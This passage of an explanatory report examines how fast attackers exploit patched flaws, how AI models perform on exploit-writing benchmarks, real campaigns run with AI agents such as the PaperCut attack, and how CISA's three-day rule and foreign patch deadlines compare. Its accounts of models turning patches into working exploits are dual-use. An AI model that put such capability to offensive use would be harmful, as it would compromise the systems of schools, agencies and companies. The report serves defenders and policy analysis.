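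But an operator can't tell in advance which patches a model will be able to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of them and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". Those ratings reflect what human experts find worth their time, so they are becoming a poor reason to postpone a patch.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is powerful, so tests designed by others carry more weight. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine using 21 of them. Anthropic ran the trials, but the benchmark's designers checked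 the results and transcripts. ExploitGym, led by several universities, has 898 tasks, with a two-hour limit for each and some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

Other experiments cover more kinds of software and show how much results depend on the definition of success. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) required a model only to trigger a flaw in the Linux kernel, starting from the patch. Every success at the higher of two settings took less than 34 minutes. *FORGE* (2026) attempted 603 CVEs in small applications that an AI system had built for the test. It triggered or exploited 409, but fully compromised only 33. *Aftershock* (2026) tried to turn known Linux flaws into Android apps that take over the phone, and succeeded in 17 of 38 attempts. Ten of those 17 had no published exploit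 of that kind to copy.

| Experiment | What counted as success | Successes | Time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | Triggering a Linux kernel flaw | 56 at the higher setting | $4.00 per attempt |
| *FORGE* | At least triggering a flaw in a test application | 409 of 603 | $1.50 per attempt |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Control of the JavaScript engine | 8 of 18 | About 12 hours for all eight |
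| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Full control from an ordinary account | 8 of 21 | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Cheng and colleagues, ExploitGym | Running forbidden code through the intended flaw | 157 of 898 | Limit of 2 hours per task |
| *Aftershock* | Full control from an Android app | 17 of 38 | Median $321 per exploit |

Triggering a flaw costs a few dollars, while using one to take control costs hundreds or thousands. The $321 figure in *Aftershock* covers only successful attempts, so attackers would spend more per exploit because they also pay for failed ones. An ordinary criminal group could still afford these sums.

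Automatic scoring can also inflate success rates. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) tested language models as judges of other models' exploits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly all of them, including bad ones, while OpenAI's o3 rejected some that worked. Anthropic's 2026 tests rely mainly on mechanical checks, such as rerunning the exploit on a fresh machine, which bad exploits are less likely to pass.

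How soon attackers get these abilities depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures cyber ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete, and finds that this time has been doubling every few months. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured before. With that gap, an open-weight model would be expected to match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. However, a jump as large as Mythos Preview's may take longer to match, and GLM-5.2 was only about as good as Opus 4.6, which produced just one exploit in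 the Firefox test.

Some attackers may not need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, knowing only roughly what it concerned. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready, which is called an embargo. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, an embargo protects users only until word of the flaw leaks. This is one developer's experience with one flaw, so it shows that such a discovery is possible but not how common it is.

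### What attackers have done with it

Reports on real attacks mix what investigators saw with what they concluded from it. In May 2026, Google described what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. Google had the exploit's code and inferred the use of AI from its style, including textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in its implementation probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which released a patch.

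Other attackers use AI to research known flaws. Zafran, a security company, relays a report that the group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check exploit code. This is good evidence that APT45 tried to work in bulk, but it does not show how many of the exploits the group went on to use. Much of the AI use Mandiant found in 2025 came later in an attack, for example in malicious programs that query a language model while they run. Such programs may make a break-in more harmful without making it happen sooner.

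Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat-intelligence business, told SecurityBrief UK that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale, in which AI systems do the work themselves, had not yet been widely observed, but at least one is now on record. Ezra and Zhang (2026) retell the security company GreyNoise's account of it in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a post for the venture-capital firm a16z. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and broke into the first victim in less than four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

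If the patches came out with the disclosure, an operator who installed them within three days would have escaped this campaign. A deadline that starts only after a confirmed attack might have started too late.

In November 2026, Google reported an AI framework that exploited patched flaws in real attacks without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). According to Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, the framework's designers built it to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them, much as Anthropic's models did in the laboratory. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that both state-backed and criminal groups are adopting systems of several cooperating agents.

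It is still unclear whether attackers as a whole are exploiting many more flaws. Greig reports that Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month. VulnCheck, which tracks far more flaws, saw a rise of only 10% in the first half of the year. Google's period includes July and August, when disclosures were highest, which may explain some of the difference.

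Google's analysts think the increase comes from attackers quickly turning selected serious flaws into exploits, rather than from a surge in new zero-days. They are more cautious about AI's role. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, says attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and published exploit code than to discover new flaws with it. That fits the laboratory results, but it is an inference from the pattern of attacks, and Google did not observe AI at work in all 141 cases.

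### Does AI explain the fall in time-to-exploit?

Zafran argues that the time between disclosure and exploitation has been shrinking for years and that AI will eliminate it permanently. It is hard to credit AI with the fall so far, because most of it came before AI models could write serious exploits on their own. Mandiant's mean time to exploitation fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. Even in early 2026, when Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test. Earlier models may well have helped human experts read patches faster, but none of the data series on exploitation measures that.

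An attacker who works from a released patch cannot attack before the release, however fast the AI is, so this use of AI can push the mean towards zero but never below it. A negative mean requires attacks that start before the patch comes out, and Google's first known case of criminals developing a zero-day exploit with AI dates from 2026. Attacks based on an open-source fix that is public before the patched version is released are a partial exception, because they would count as zero-days even though the fix had revealed the flaw.

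Mandiant links its negative figure to zero-day attacks and to espionage groups that target network edge devices, such as routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so intruders can stay for a long time. Intruders using one malicious program, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't establish when a longer intrusion began.

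This explanation is incomplete, because Google counted fewer zero-days in 2025 than in 2023. The cause still matters, because a shorter deadline can help against criminals who use AI to exploit a flaw patched last week, but not against spies who enter a router months before the patch exists.

The figures for early 2026 do not show a clear effect of AI either. In VulnCheck's data, the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before publication day fell, while the median gap shortened. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview during those months, and both the PaperCut campaign and Google's November report came later. If AI is now speeding up attackers, the change should appear first in N-days, especially in closed-source software such as Windows, where working out a flaw from its patch used to take experts weeks. Yearly averages will show the change late, since Mandiant's figure for 2026 is unlikely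 to appear before 2027, and a few long espionage campaigns could distort that figure.

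## What does the US three-day rule require?

CISA's BOD 26-04 requires federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but lets them leave many lesser flaws until they next upgrade the system. CISA aimed the directive at attacks that follow soon after a patch. Its reason is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation, according to the directive's text as reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

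### From severity scores to known attacks

Earlier directives sorted flaws more crudely, by severity. In 2015, BOD 15-01 gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, issued on 29 April 2019, cut that to 15 days and set 30 days for flaws rated high. The clock started when a government scan first detected the flaw, rather than when the agency learned of it. The ratings came from CVSS, so agencies had to rush to fix severe flaws that nobody was attacking but had no deadline for lower-rated flaws in active use. The scans were run only from outside agency networks, so the rule did not cover internal systems.

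BOD 22-01, of 3 November 2021, created the KEV catalog and covered internal systems too. Its default deadline for recent flaws was two weeks, but CISA could set other dates and often did. Tod Beardsley ran the catalog at CISA before joining runZero, which sells network scanning. His *KEVology* lists the last twelve flaws that CISA added in 2025. Eight had a deadline of 21 days and four had seven days. Those four were in products from Cisco, Fortinet, SonicWall and WatchGuard, which make firewalls and other network equipment.

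Even a seven-day deadline was long by the government's own figures. In the 2021 directive, CISA reported that attackers had used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days. The agencies' patching period began after disclosure, when CISA listed the flaw.

BOD 26-04 replaced the 2019 and 2021 directives on 10 June 2026. It keeps internet exposure as a criterion from the first and known attacks from the second, and adds two criteria about what an attacker can do with a flaw.

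### Four questions, sixteen combinations

An agency finds its deadline by answering four questions about a flaw and the system that contains it:

- Is the system publicly exposed, so that strangers can reach it over a network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does the exploit give total control of the vulnerable software, or only partial control?

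An exploit that reliably reveals login details counts as total control, while one that only knocks the software out of service counts as partial. CISA publishes the answers on KEV status, automation and control for every CVE. Each agency has to judge exposure for its own systems, and a system counts as exposed if any one scanning method finds it reachable.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities. Its table condenses to this grid:

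| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + triage |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

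A flaw must be patched within three days if at least three answers are "yes", counting total control as a "yes". With fewer than three, the deadline depends on which answers are "yes". A KEV listing alone shortens the deadline to 14 days, whereas total control alone sets no deadline before the next major upgrade. The rule also requires forensic triage when a three-day flaw is in the KEV catalog and gives total control.

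In CERT/CC's table, a KEV flaw that gives attackers total control of a system gets 14 days if the system is internal and the attack cannot be automated. The same flaw can wait for the next upgrade if it is not in the KEV catalog. Some summaries, including The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, incorrectly describe the three-day deadline and the check for intruders as applying whenever attackers can take complete control of a system.

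The biggest change from the 2021 rule is a three-day deadline for some flaws that are not in the catalog. It applies when the flaw is on an exposed system, is automatable and gives an attacker total control, even if no one has reported an attack. Such a deadline could have been just short enough to stop the PaperCut attackers, if CISA had rated the flaws automatable and the agency had found them at once.

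If CISA has not listed a flaw, the clock starts only when the agency identifies the flaw on a system and updates the federal dashboard, so slow scanning delays the deadline. Once CISA lists a flaw, the three days run from the listing, even if the agency needs a week to find where it uses the software.

### One flaw on two systems

The invented file-server flaw from the life-cycle example lets a stranger run commands by sending a crafted file name, so it is automatable and gives the attacker total control. Suppose an agency runs the program on a public server and an internal one. Its scan finds the flaw on both servers on day 2, the day after the CVE record appears. As before, the first attack comes on day 5 and CISA lists the flaw on day 10. The middle column below shows what happens if the agency disconnects the public server from the internet on day 4.

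| Day | Public server, left online | Public server, disconnected on day 4 | Internal server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2: scan finds the flaw | 3 days, due day 5 | 3 days, due day 5 | 60 days, due day 62 |
| 4: agency disconnects one server | Due day 5 | 60 days, due day 62 | Due day 62 |
| 10: CISA lists the flaw | Overdue if unpatched; triage added | 3 days + triage, due day 13 | 3 days + triage, due day 13 |

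Disconnecting the server on day 4 gives the agency weeks more to fix the flaw, but the listing removes most of that extra time. Disconnecting it after day 10 would not extend the deadline, because a listed flaw that is automatable and gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days on internal systems too. CISA presumably worries that an intruder already inside could spread quickly from one machine to the next.

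If a listed flaw gives attackers total control but they cannot automate its exploitation, disconnecting an exposed system extends the deadline from three days to 14. Read literally, the rule also no longer requires forensic triage once the system is disconnected. An agency would be unwise to skip triage, though, because someone may have broken in while the system was still online.

The directive's wording leaves the internal server's due date somewhat unclear, because the three days run from listing or discovery, whichever comes first. This server's discovery came first, on day 2, which would make the patch due on day 5, long before CISA listed the flaw. Day 13 is the more sensible reading, and it fits the due dates CISA set in June 2026, which were three days after listing.

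### Looking for intruders while the clock runs

The directive's definition of an adequate triage points to CISA's implementation guidance, which contains a schedule. Inside Privacy summarises it, counting hours from the moment CISA lists the flaw:

| Hours after listing | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team and set up communications that do not rely on the suspect network |
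| 2–24 | Save evidence that would vanish when the machine loses power, then install critical patches |
| 6–24 | Contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder too early |
| 24–48 | Search the evidence for unauthorised access, movement to other systems and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline of events, and decide whether to escalate |

In the second step, an agency that starts collecting evidence only after patching could lose the most useful part of it. Some malicious programs exist only in a machine's memory, so installing a patch and restarting the machine erases them and the proof that they were there. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) nonetheless uses the term "post-remediation" triage. IANS Research expects most triage to consist of searching for known traces of an attack, but it advises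 agencies to prepare for deeper investigations, which take more skill.

An agency that follows this schedule has less than a day for the patch itself. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera, acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that deadline. Yet the guidance schedules critical patching within 24 hours of the listing. The binding limit remains three days, but an agency that spends all three on patching has no time left to analyse what it found.

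Weekends count: the PeopleSoft deadline of June 2026 ran from a Friday to the following Monday.

In the triage cases, the directive accepts either remediation or mitigation within the three days, so if an agency cannot install a patch in time, isolating the system can be enough at first. The directive makes no such explicit allowance for the three-day cases without triage. This is odd, because in those cases either nobody has reported an attack or the attacker gains only partial control.

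### Who must comply, and by when

CISA introduced the duties in three stages. From 10 June 2026, agencies had to revise their policies and follow the due dates in the KEV catalog. Within 60 days, they had to extend their procedures beyond the catalog to CVEs in general. FedRAMP gives 7 August as the date for that step, though 60 days from 10 June is 9 August. The full table of deadlines becomes binding after 180 days, on 7 December 2026. By then, agencies must also label every system that outsiders can reach, and agencies without fully automated reporting must send CISA their figures every seven days instead of every two weeks.

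The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies run. It does cover systems that a company operates on an agency's behalf, but the company has to comply only if its contract requires it, so agencies must review their contracts and add the necessary terms. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* warns that people may mistake the timelines, which it calls "bordering on unrealistic", for a standard that every organisation should meet. CISA has contributed to this risk by urging state governments and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt similar rules.

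Cloud providers face firmer rules. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until 2028, but moved the date forward to 7 December 2026 because of BOD 26-04. A provider that is not ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies of the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence that attackers can't. Under CISA's table, that assumption shortens the deadline from 14 days to three for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed system. But FedRAMP lets providers miss the deadlines for KEV flaws if they have valid technical reasons.

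Agencies risk much less, because BOD 26-04 contains no penalties. Under its predecessor, agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not punish those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA relies on embarrassment and escalation instead. Under the 2019 directive, it sent late agencies a half-completed remediation plan, gave them three working days to fill in the rest, and could take the matter to their senior officials. Under BOD 26-04, it reports each year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director. CISA credits the 2015 directive, which also relied on reports, with a substantial fall in the number of overdue critical flaws, but it gives no figures.

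CISA also does not grant formal exceptions. It issued no waivers under BOD 22-01, and an agency that could not apply a patch had to contact CISA to discuss alternatives. According to Wiley Rein, the new guidance handles such cases in much the same way.

### How late the listings come

For most exploited flaws, the strictest deadline starts when CISA lists the flaw, and a slow listing can add more delay than a short deadline removes. In *The KEV gap*, Kjoelen (2026), the chief information security officer of the security company Barracuda, examined the 740 flaws that CISA had listed since the start of 2023. For the 608 published in 2022 or later, the median time from the CVE record to the listing was nine days. CISA listed 48% of them within a week, but one in ten took more than about ten months.

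The remaining 132 flaws were older, typically about five and a half years old when CISA listed them. One of them, the flaw that the Conficker worm exploited, was published in 2008 and listed in May 2026. Attackers may have returned to an old flaw only recently, so such delays do not necessarily mean that CISA was slow.

Kjoelen found that the median for newer flaws rose from six days in 2023 to 14 in 2026. Part of that rise may come from his counting every flaw published since 2022 as new, which means the oldest could be two years old in 2023 and more than four in 2026. Rapid7's median for the same interval fell from 2024 to 2025, so it is doubtful whether CISA has become slower.

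These intervals start from publication, so they don't show how long attackers had been at work before the listing, which would be more useful to an agency. Attackers could start exploiting a flaw three days after publication and CISA could list it on day six, so Kjoelen goes too far in arguing that a flaw listed within a week of publication was almost certainly under attack before it became public.

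Other evidence is more direct but more selective. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that collects threat warnings from social media. It picked up eight flaws 0.4 to 13.4 days before CISA listed them in March and April 2026, with a lead of less than two days for five of them. These are only the cases where the system was ahead, so they do not measure the typical delay. Beardsley found that ready-made attack tools often appeared days, weeks or even years before a flaw entered the catalog.

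CISA never lists some exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, Garrity recorded attacks on VulnCheck's decoy systems that used 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalog. VulnCheck sells data from a larger catalog, so the comparison favours its product. Many of the missing flaws may be in software that matters little to federal agencies, such as WordPress plugins, and Beardsley explains that CISA deliberately leaves out such flaws.

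A prediction score such as EPSS would rarely give earlier warning than a KEV listing. Kjoelen checked when each flaw's EPSS score first passed 10%. Only 19% of the flaws passed that level before CISA listed them, by an average of 201 days. Another 57% passed it only after the listing, probably because EPSS takes KEV listings into account.

Wiley Rein's objection about flaws that attackers exploit before they are listed is therefore partly valid. The three-day deadline for unlisted flaws addresses it only on exposed systems, and only when attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control. If attackers are already using an unlisted flaw that they cannot automate and that gives only partial control, an agency has 60 days to fix it on an exposed system.

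The lawyers' other objection concerns flaws without a patch. CISA adds a flaw to the catalog only if it has a clear remedy, so one that is hard to fix can be left out. Beardsley gives the example of a Windows flaw that the BlackLotus malware uses. It was still missing from the catalog in January 2026 because the remedy took considerable effort and expertise, and CISA could hardly order agencies to switch off Windows.

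Even when a patch exists, an agency may not yet have it in a form it can install. Many organisations get open-source software through a distributor, which has to package the maker's fix first. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 50 flaws for which the first recorded fix, usually a distributor's package, came after a catalog listed the flaw. The median wait was 7.2 days. The sample is small, and some fixes may have existed earlier without a dated record. But an agency that depended on such a package would have missed a three-day deadline through no fault of its own, unless it isolated the system or stopped using it.

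### Can agencies manage three days?

CISA argues that the three-day deadline is workable mainly because few flaws will fall under it. When it applied the new deadlines to one large agency, 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* and The Record attribute these figures to a single agency. AFCEA presents them as applying to federal agencies in general, which a test of one agency cannot establish.

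Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he remained "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace today, CyberScoop reports.

He and CISA can both be right about the numbers. The catalog grew from 1,488 entries on 14 January 2026 to 1,766 on 3 November, or nearly one new flaw a day. Beardsley calculated that 32% of the January entries let an attacker break in over the network without a password or any action by the victim. His criteria are not identical to CISA's, but such flaws would probably get a three-day deadline on exposed systems. If new entries resemble the old ones, about two flaws a week would get that deadline.

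No agency runs every affected product, so each will face fewer. But a large department with varied software could have a new three-day case every few weeks, or more often, even if such cases make up only 1% of its open flaws. The pace of listings is also rising. Kjoelen's figures work out at about 17 a month from 2023 to mid-2026, compared with about 29 a month between January and November 2026.

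Butera responded that agencies had 180 days to prepare and that CISA can help them with triage. He also said that CISA had discussed the deadlines with a few agencies in advance, and that putting off low-risk flaws would free up time for urgent ones. Deferral does reduce the total workload, but the routine work it saves is spread over the year, which doesn't ensure that the right people are available when a three-day case falls on a weekend. AFCEA notes that agencies have also had severe budget and staff cuts.

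Deferral also carries risk. CISA prioritizes flaws at the edge of a network because intruders who are already inside mostly move around with legitimate administrative tools, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. However, CISA warned in its 2021 directive that attackers chain flaws, using one to get in and others to gain more privileges. Attackers had exploited all of the roughly one thousand flaws that were in the catalog in January but did not meet Beardsley's criteria for direct entry.

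Under BOD 26-04, an agency may leave an internal flaw of this kind unpatched until the next upgrade, even if it gives an attacker total control. Once CISA lists the flaw, the agency has 14 days to patch it, or three if attackers can automate its use. Whether waiting is safe depends on how many agencies are attacked through such flaws before CISA lists them, and CISA has published no estimate. CISA must reassess the deadlines every fiscal year and, between reviews, keep studying individual cases to see whether the deadlines should be even shorter.

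## How do other countries and industries set their deadlines?

The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, advised organisations to patch or mitigate within 48 hours any flaw that the maker rates critical. It gave this advice well before CISA settled on three days, and after assessing how long attackers take on average to exploit a new flaw. Other rules allow two weeks, a month or more than two months for the same flaw.

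The number of days is a poor guide to how strict a rule is, because rules also differ in what starts the clock, what counts as compliance and what happens to an organisation that is late. The table compares five rules. The Essential Eight is the Australian agency's set of baseline security measures. Cyber Essentials is a certificate backed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and CERT-In is India's national computer emergency response team. PCI DSS is the card companies' standard for businesses that handle card data. CIP-007 comes from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American power grid.

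| Rule | What starts the clock | Time for a serious flaw | What counts as compliance | If the organisation is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essential Eight | Release of the patch | 48 hours for urgent flaws in online services, otherwise two weeks | Patch or maker's mitigation; exceptions with compensating controls | It may lose its maturity rating |
| Cyber Essentials | Release of the patch | 14 days | A fix the maker approves | It fails the assessment |
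| CERT-In guidance | Not stated | 12 hours to 5 days | Usually a patch or mitigation | No stated penalty |
| PCI DSS | Release of the patch | One month | Patch, or a compensating control that an assessor reviews | Card companies can impose fines through its bank |
| NERC CIP-007 | Release, then the utility's own assessment | 35 days to assess, 35 more to act | Patch or a dated mitigation plan | Regulators can fine it |

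### Two days in Australia, two weeks in Britain

The 48-hour limit covers online services. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* (2025), it applies at all three maturity levels if the maker rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. According to Motadata's *The Essential Eight*, a software vendor's guide, browsers, email programs and office software get two weeks at the lower two levels, but 48 hours in urgent cases at the highest. Servers that do not face the internet get a month. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Patching applications and operating systems* (2025) shortens that to 48 hours for urgent flaws, but only in high-threat environments.

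An operator's two days start when the maker releases the patch, so an operator that notices the release late has less time to install it. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore also requires operators to scan online services for missing patches at least once a day. Under BOD 26-04, by contrast, an agency's time to fix an unlisted flaw starts only when the agency finds the flaw.

Cyber Essentials also counts its deadline from an update's release, but allows 14 days. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the version in force since April 2026, applies that limit to updates that fix a flaw the maker calls critical or high risk, updates that fix a flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, and updates for which the maker gives no severity. If one update contains fixes of mixed severity, the most serious fix sets the deadline for all. The NCSC considers anything longer than 14 days a serious risk,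 but adds that "a shorter period may not be practical".

None of these criteria depends on whether attackers are using the flaw. The Cisco flaw that CISA listed in June 2026 scored 6.5, so a British firm would have had no mandatory deadline for fixing it unless Cisco rated it high or released the fix together with one for a more serious flaw. The NCSC strongly recommends installing every update within 14 days, but a firm can pass without doing so.

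The British rule is stricter in other ways. A configuration change or script counts as a fix only if the maker approves it, so an operator cannot meet the deadline with a firewall rule of its own. Since April 2026, the assessment has included two questions on whether the applicant installs all serious updates within 14 days, and applicants that don't comply fail the whole assessment, according to GRC Solutions' *The Cyber Essentials scheme’s 2026 update and what it means*. Firms that want the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, also undergo a technical audit. Manx Technology Group's *Cyber Essentials 2026* reports that if the first random sample of devices fails, assessors now test a new one, so a firm can no longer pass by repairing only the devices that failed.

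The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) accepts exceptions, which need not lower an organisation's maturity level, if the organisation uses compensating controls and reviews them regularly. An Australian organisation that cannot patch an old server within 48 hours may therefore keep its rating. A British firm that patches a similar server on day 15 may lose its certificate, so the British deadline may be harder to avoid even though it is seven times as long.

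### India's twelve hours

India's figures are the shortest. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), issued on 25 May, gives these timelines:

- 12 hours, where feasible, for known exploited flaws in "internet-facing and crown-jewel systems"
- one day for critical flaws that are exposed to the outside, and for known exploited flaws on internal systems
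- three days for critical flaws on high-value internal systems
- five days for other high-severity flaws, depending on the organisation's priorities

India's CERT-In gives 12 hours as an indicative time for patching exposed flaws, as the text of Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* explains, although the headline calls it a deadline. CERT-In encourages organisations to adopt the recommendations according to their own risks, but its separate directions require them to report cyber incidents within six hours.

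The twelve-hour deadline is more realistic than it sounds because an organisation can meet it by disconnecting the server. An organisation can exceed the one-day deadline for a known exploited flaw on an internal system if it applies and documents compensating controls. If no patch exists, CERT-In recommends isolation, access restrictions, closer monitoring or switching off the affected feature. The deadlines can therefore apply before the maker releases a patch, unlike deadlines that count from the patch's release.

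The wording leaves some doubt about which systems get 12 hours. CSO Online's *Indian CERT urges firms to contain exploited internet-facing flaws within 12 hours* (2026) applies the timeline only to crown-jewel systems that face the internet, while Infosecurity Magazine applies it to internet-facing flaws generally. The broader reading makes more sense because, under the narrower one, an exploited flaw on an ordinary public server would have no timeline of its own, while the same flaw on an internal server would have a one-day timeline.

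CERT-In has also shortened the time allowed for patching, without much reducing the number of flaws that must be fixed quickly. CISA could ask for fixes within three days because it let most flaws wait. India's five-day deadline covers high-severity flaws whether or not anyone is attacking them, so an organisation that took it literally would have far more urgent work than a US agency. CERT-In's reference to priorities lets the organisation put off some of that work, but this makes the five-day deadline much weaker.

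The guidance could become binding. The law firm JSA (2026) points out that CERT-In has the legal power to issue directions. Walia, Chandra and Prakash (2026), at another firm, think the threat of an AI-enabled incident may push the government to regulate soon.

### One flaw under three rules

Suppose the maker of the invented file server releases its patch at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027. The first attack comes five days later, on Saturday, 6 February. The server faces the internet, and CERT-In's clock is assumed to start at release. The due dates depend on how the maker rates the flaw:

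| Rule | Maker rates the flaw critical | Maker rates the flaw high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERT-In guidance | 2 February | 6 February |
| Essential Eight | 3 February | 15 February, or about 8 February once an exploit exists |
| Cyber Essentials | 15 February | 15 February |

If the maker rates the flaw critical, an operator that meets the Indian or Australian date has patched before the first attack. An operator that waits until the last day Cyber Essentials allows has by then been open to attack for nine days. PCI DSS would give the operator until 1 March. The operator in the original example, which installed the patch on day 22, would miss the Indian, Australian and Cyber Essentials dates in either column but would still comply with PCI DSS.

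If the maker rates the flaw "high", Australia's rule loses most of its advantage. The operator at first has two weeks, but the attack on 6 February proves that a working exploit exists, which shortens the deadline to 48 hours. Read literally, the rule counts those 48 hours from the patch's release, so they ended on 3 February and the operator is already late when the exploit appears. Counting from the exploit's appearance is fairer, but the resulting deadline of 8 February is still two days after the first attack. The operator's deadline therefore depends heavily on the maker's rating, and makers can misjudge how attackable a flaw is, as Microsoft did in Anthropic's Windows test.

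### A patch by a date, or a decision by a date

Cyber Essentials comes closest to simply requiring a patch by a set date. PCI DSS does much the same for critical flaws, but the business ranks the flaws using a process the standard prescribes, and chooses the time limit for any ranked below critical. If a legitimate technical or business reason prevents the business from meeting a requirement, it can document a compensating control for an assessor to review.

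NERC requires utilities to decide how to handle a patch by a deadline, but not necessarily to install it by then. Under CIP-007-6, which took effect in 2016, a utility must check at least every 35 days whether newly released patches apply to its more important control systems. If a patch applies, the utility has another 35 days after assessing it to install it or write a dated plan for mitigating the flaw, with the steps it will take and a timeframe for completing them. A senior manager must approve any extension to that timeframe.

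These steps can take almost 70 days. Suppose a utility runs the file-server program on a control network and finished its last assessment on 31 January, one day before the patch came out. It must finish the next assessment by 7 March and install the patch or write a plan by 11 April, 69 days after release. If it plans to install the patch during an autumn shutdown, it is still compliant.

A written plan does not stop an attacker who reaches the system before it is patched. But it lets the utility delay a patch that might disrupt the power supply without breaking the rule, and it gives an inspector something to check. US law also allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. An operator under a strict patch-by-date rule cannot substitute a plan for a patch, so it may hide the systems it cannot patch or leave them out of the assessment's scope. A decision rule works badly when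 writing plans becomes easier than patching, because the operator chooses the plan's end date.

The Australian and Indian rules fall between the two designs. They set short deadlines but accept documented alternatives in at least some cases. This may be the only way to set 12- or 48-hour deadlines for organisations with very different systems, but it means an organisation can comply without removing the flaw.

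### Which rules have changed because of AI?

Of the five, only CERT-In's timelines are a direct response to AI. Australia's emphasis on patching within 48 hours dates from 2023, and NERC's 35-day steps are older. PCI DSS has become more lenient. Version 4.0 (2022) required patches for critical and high-severity flaws within a month, but version 4.0.1 (June 2024) went back to requiring this only for critical flaws.

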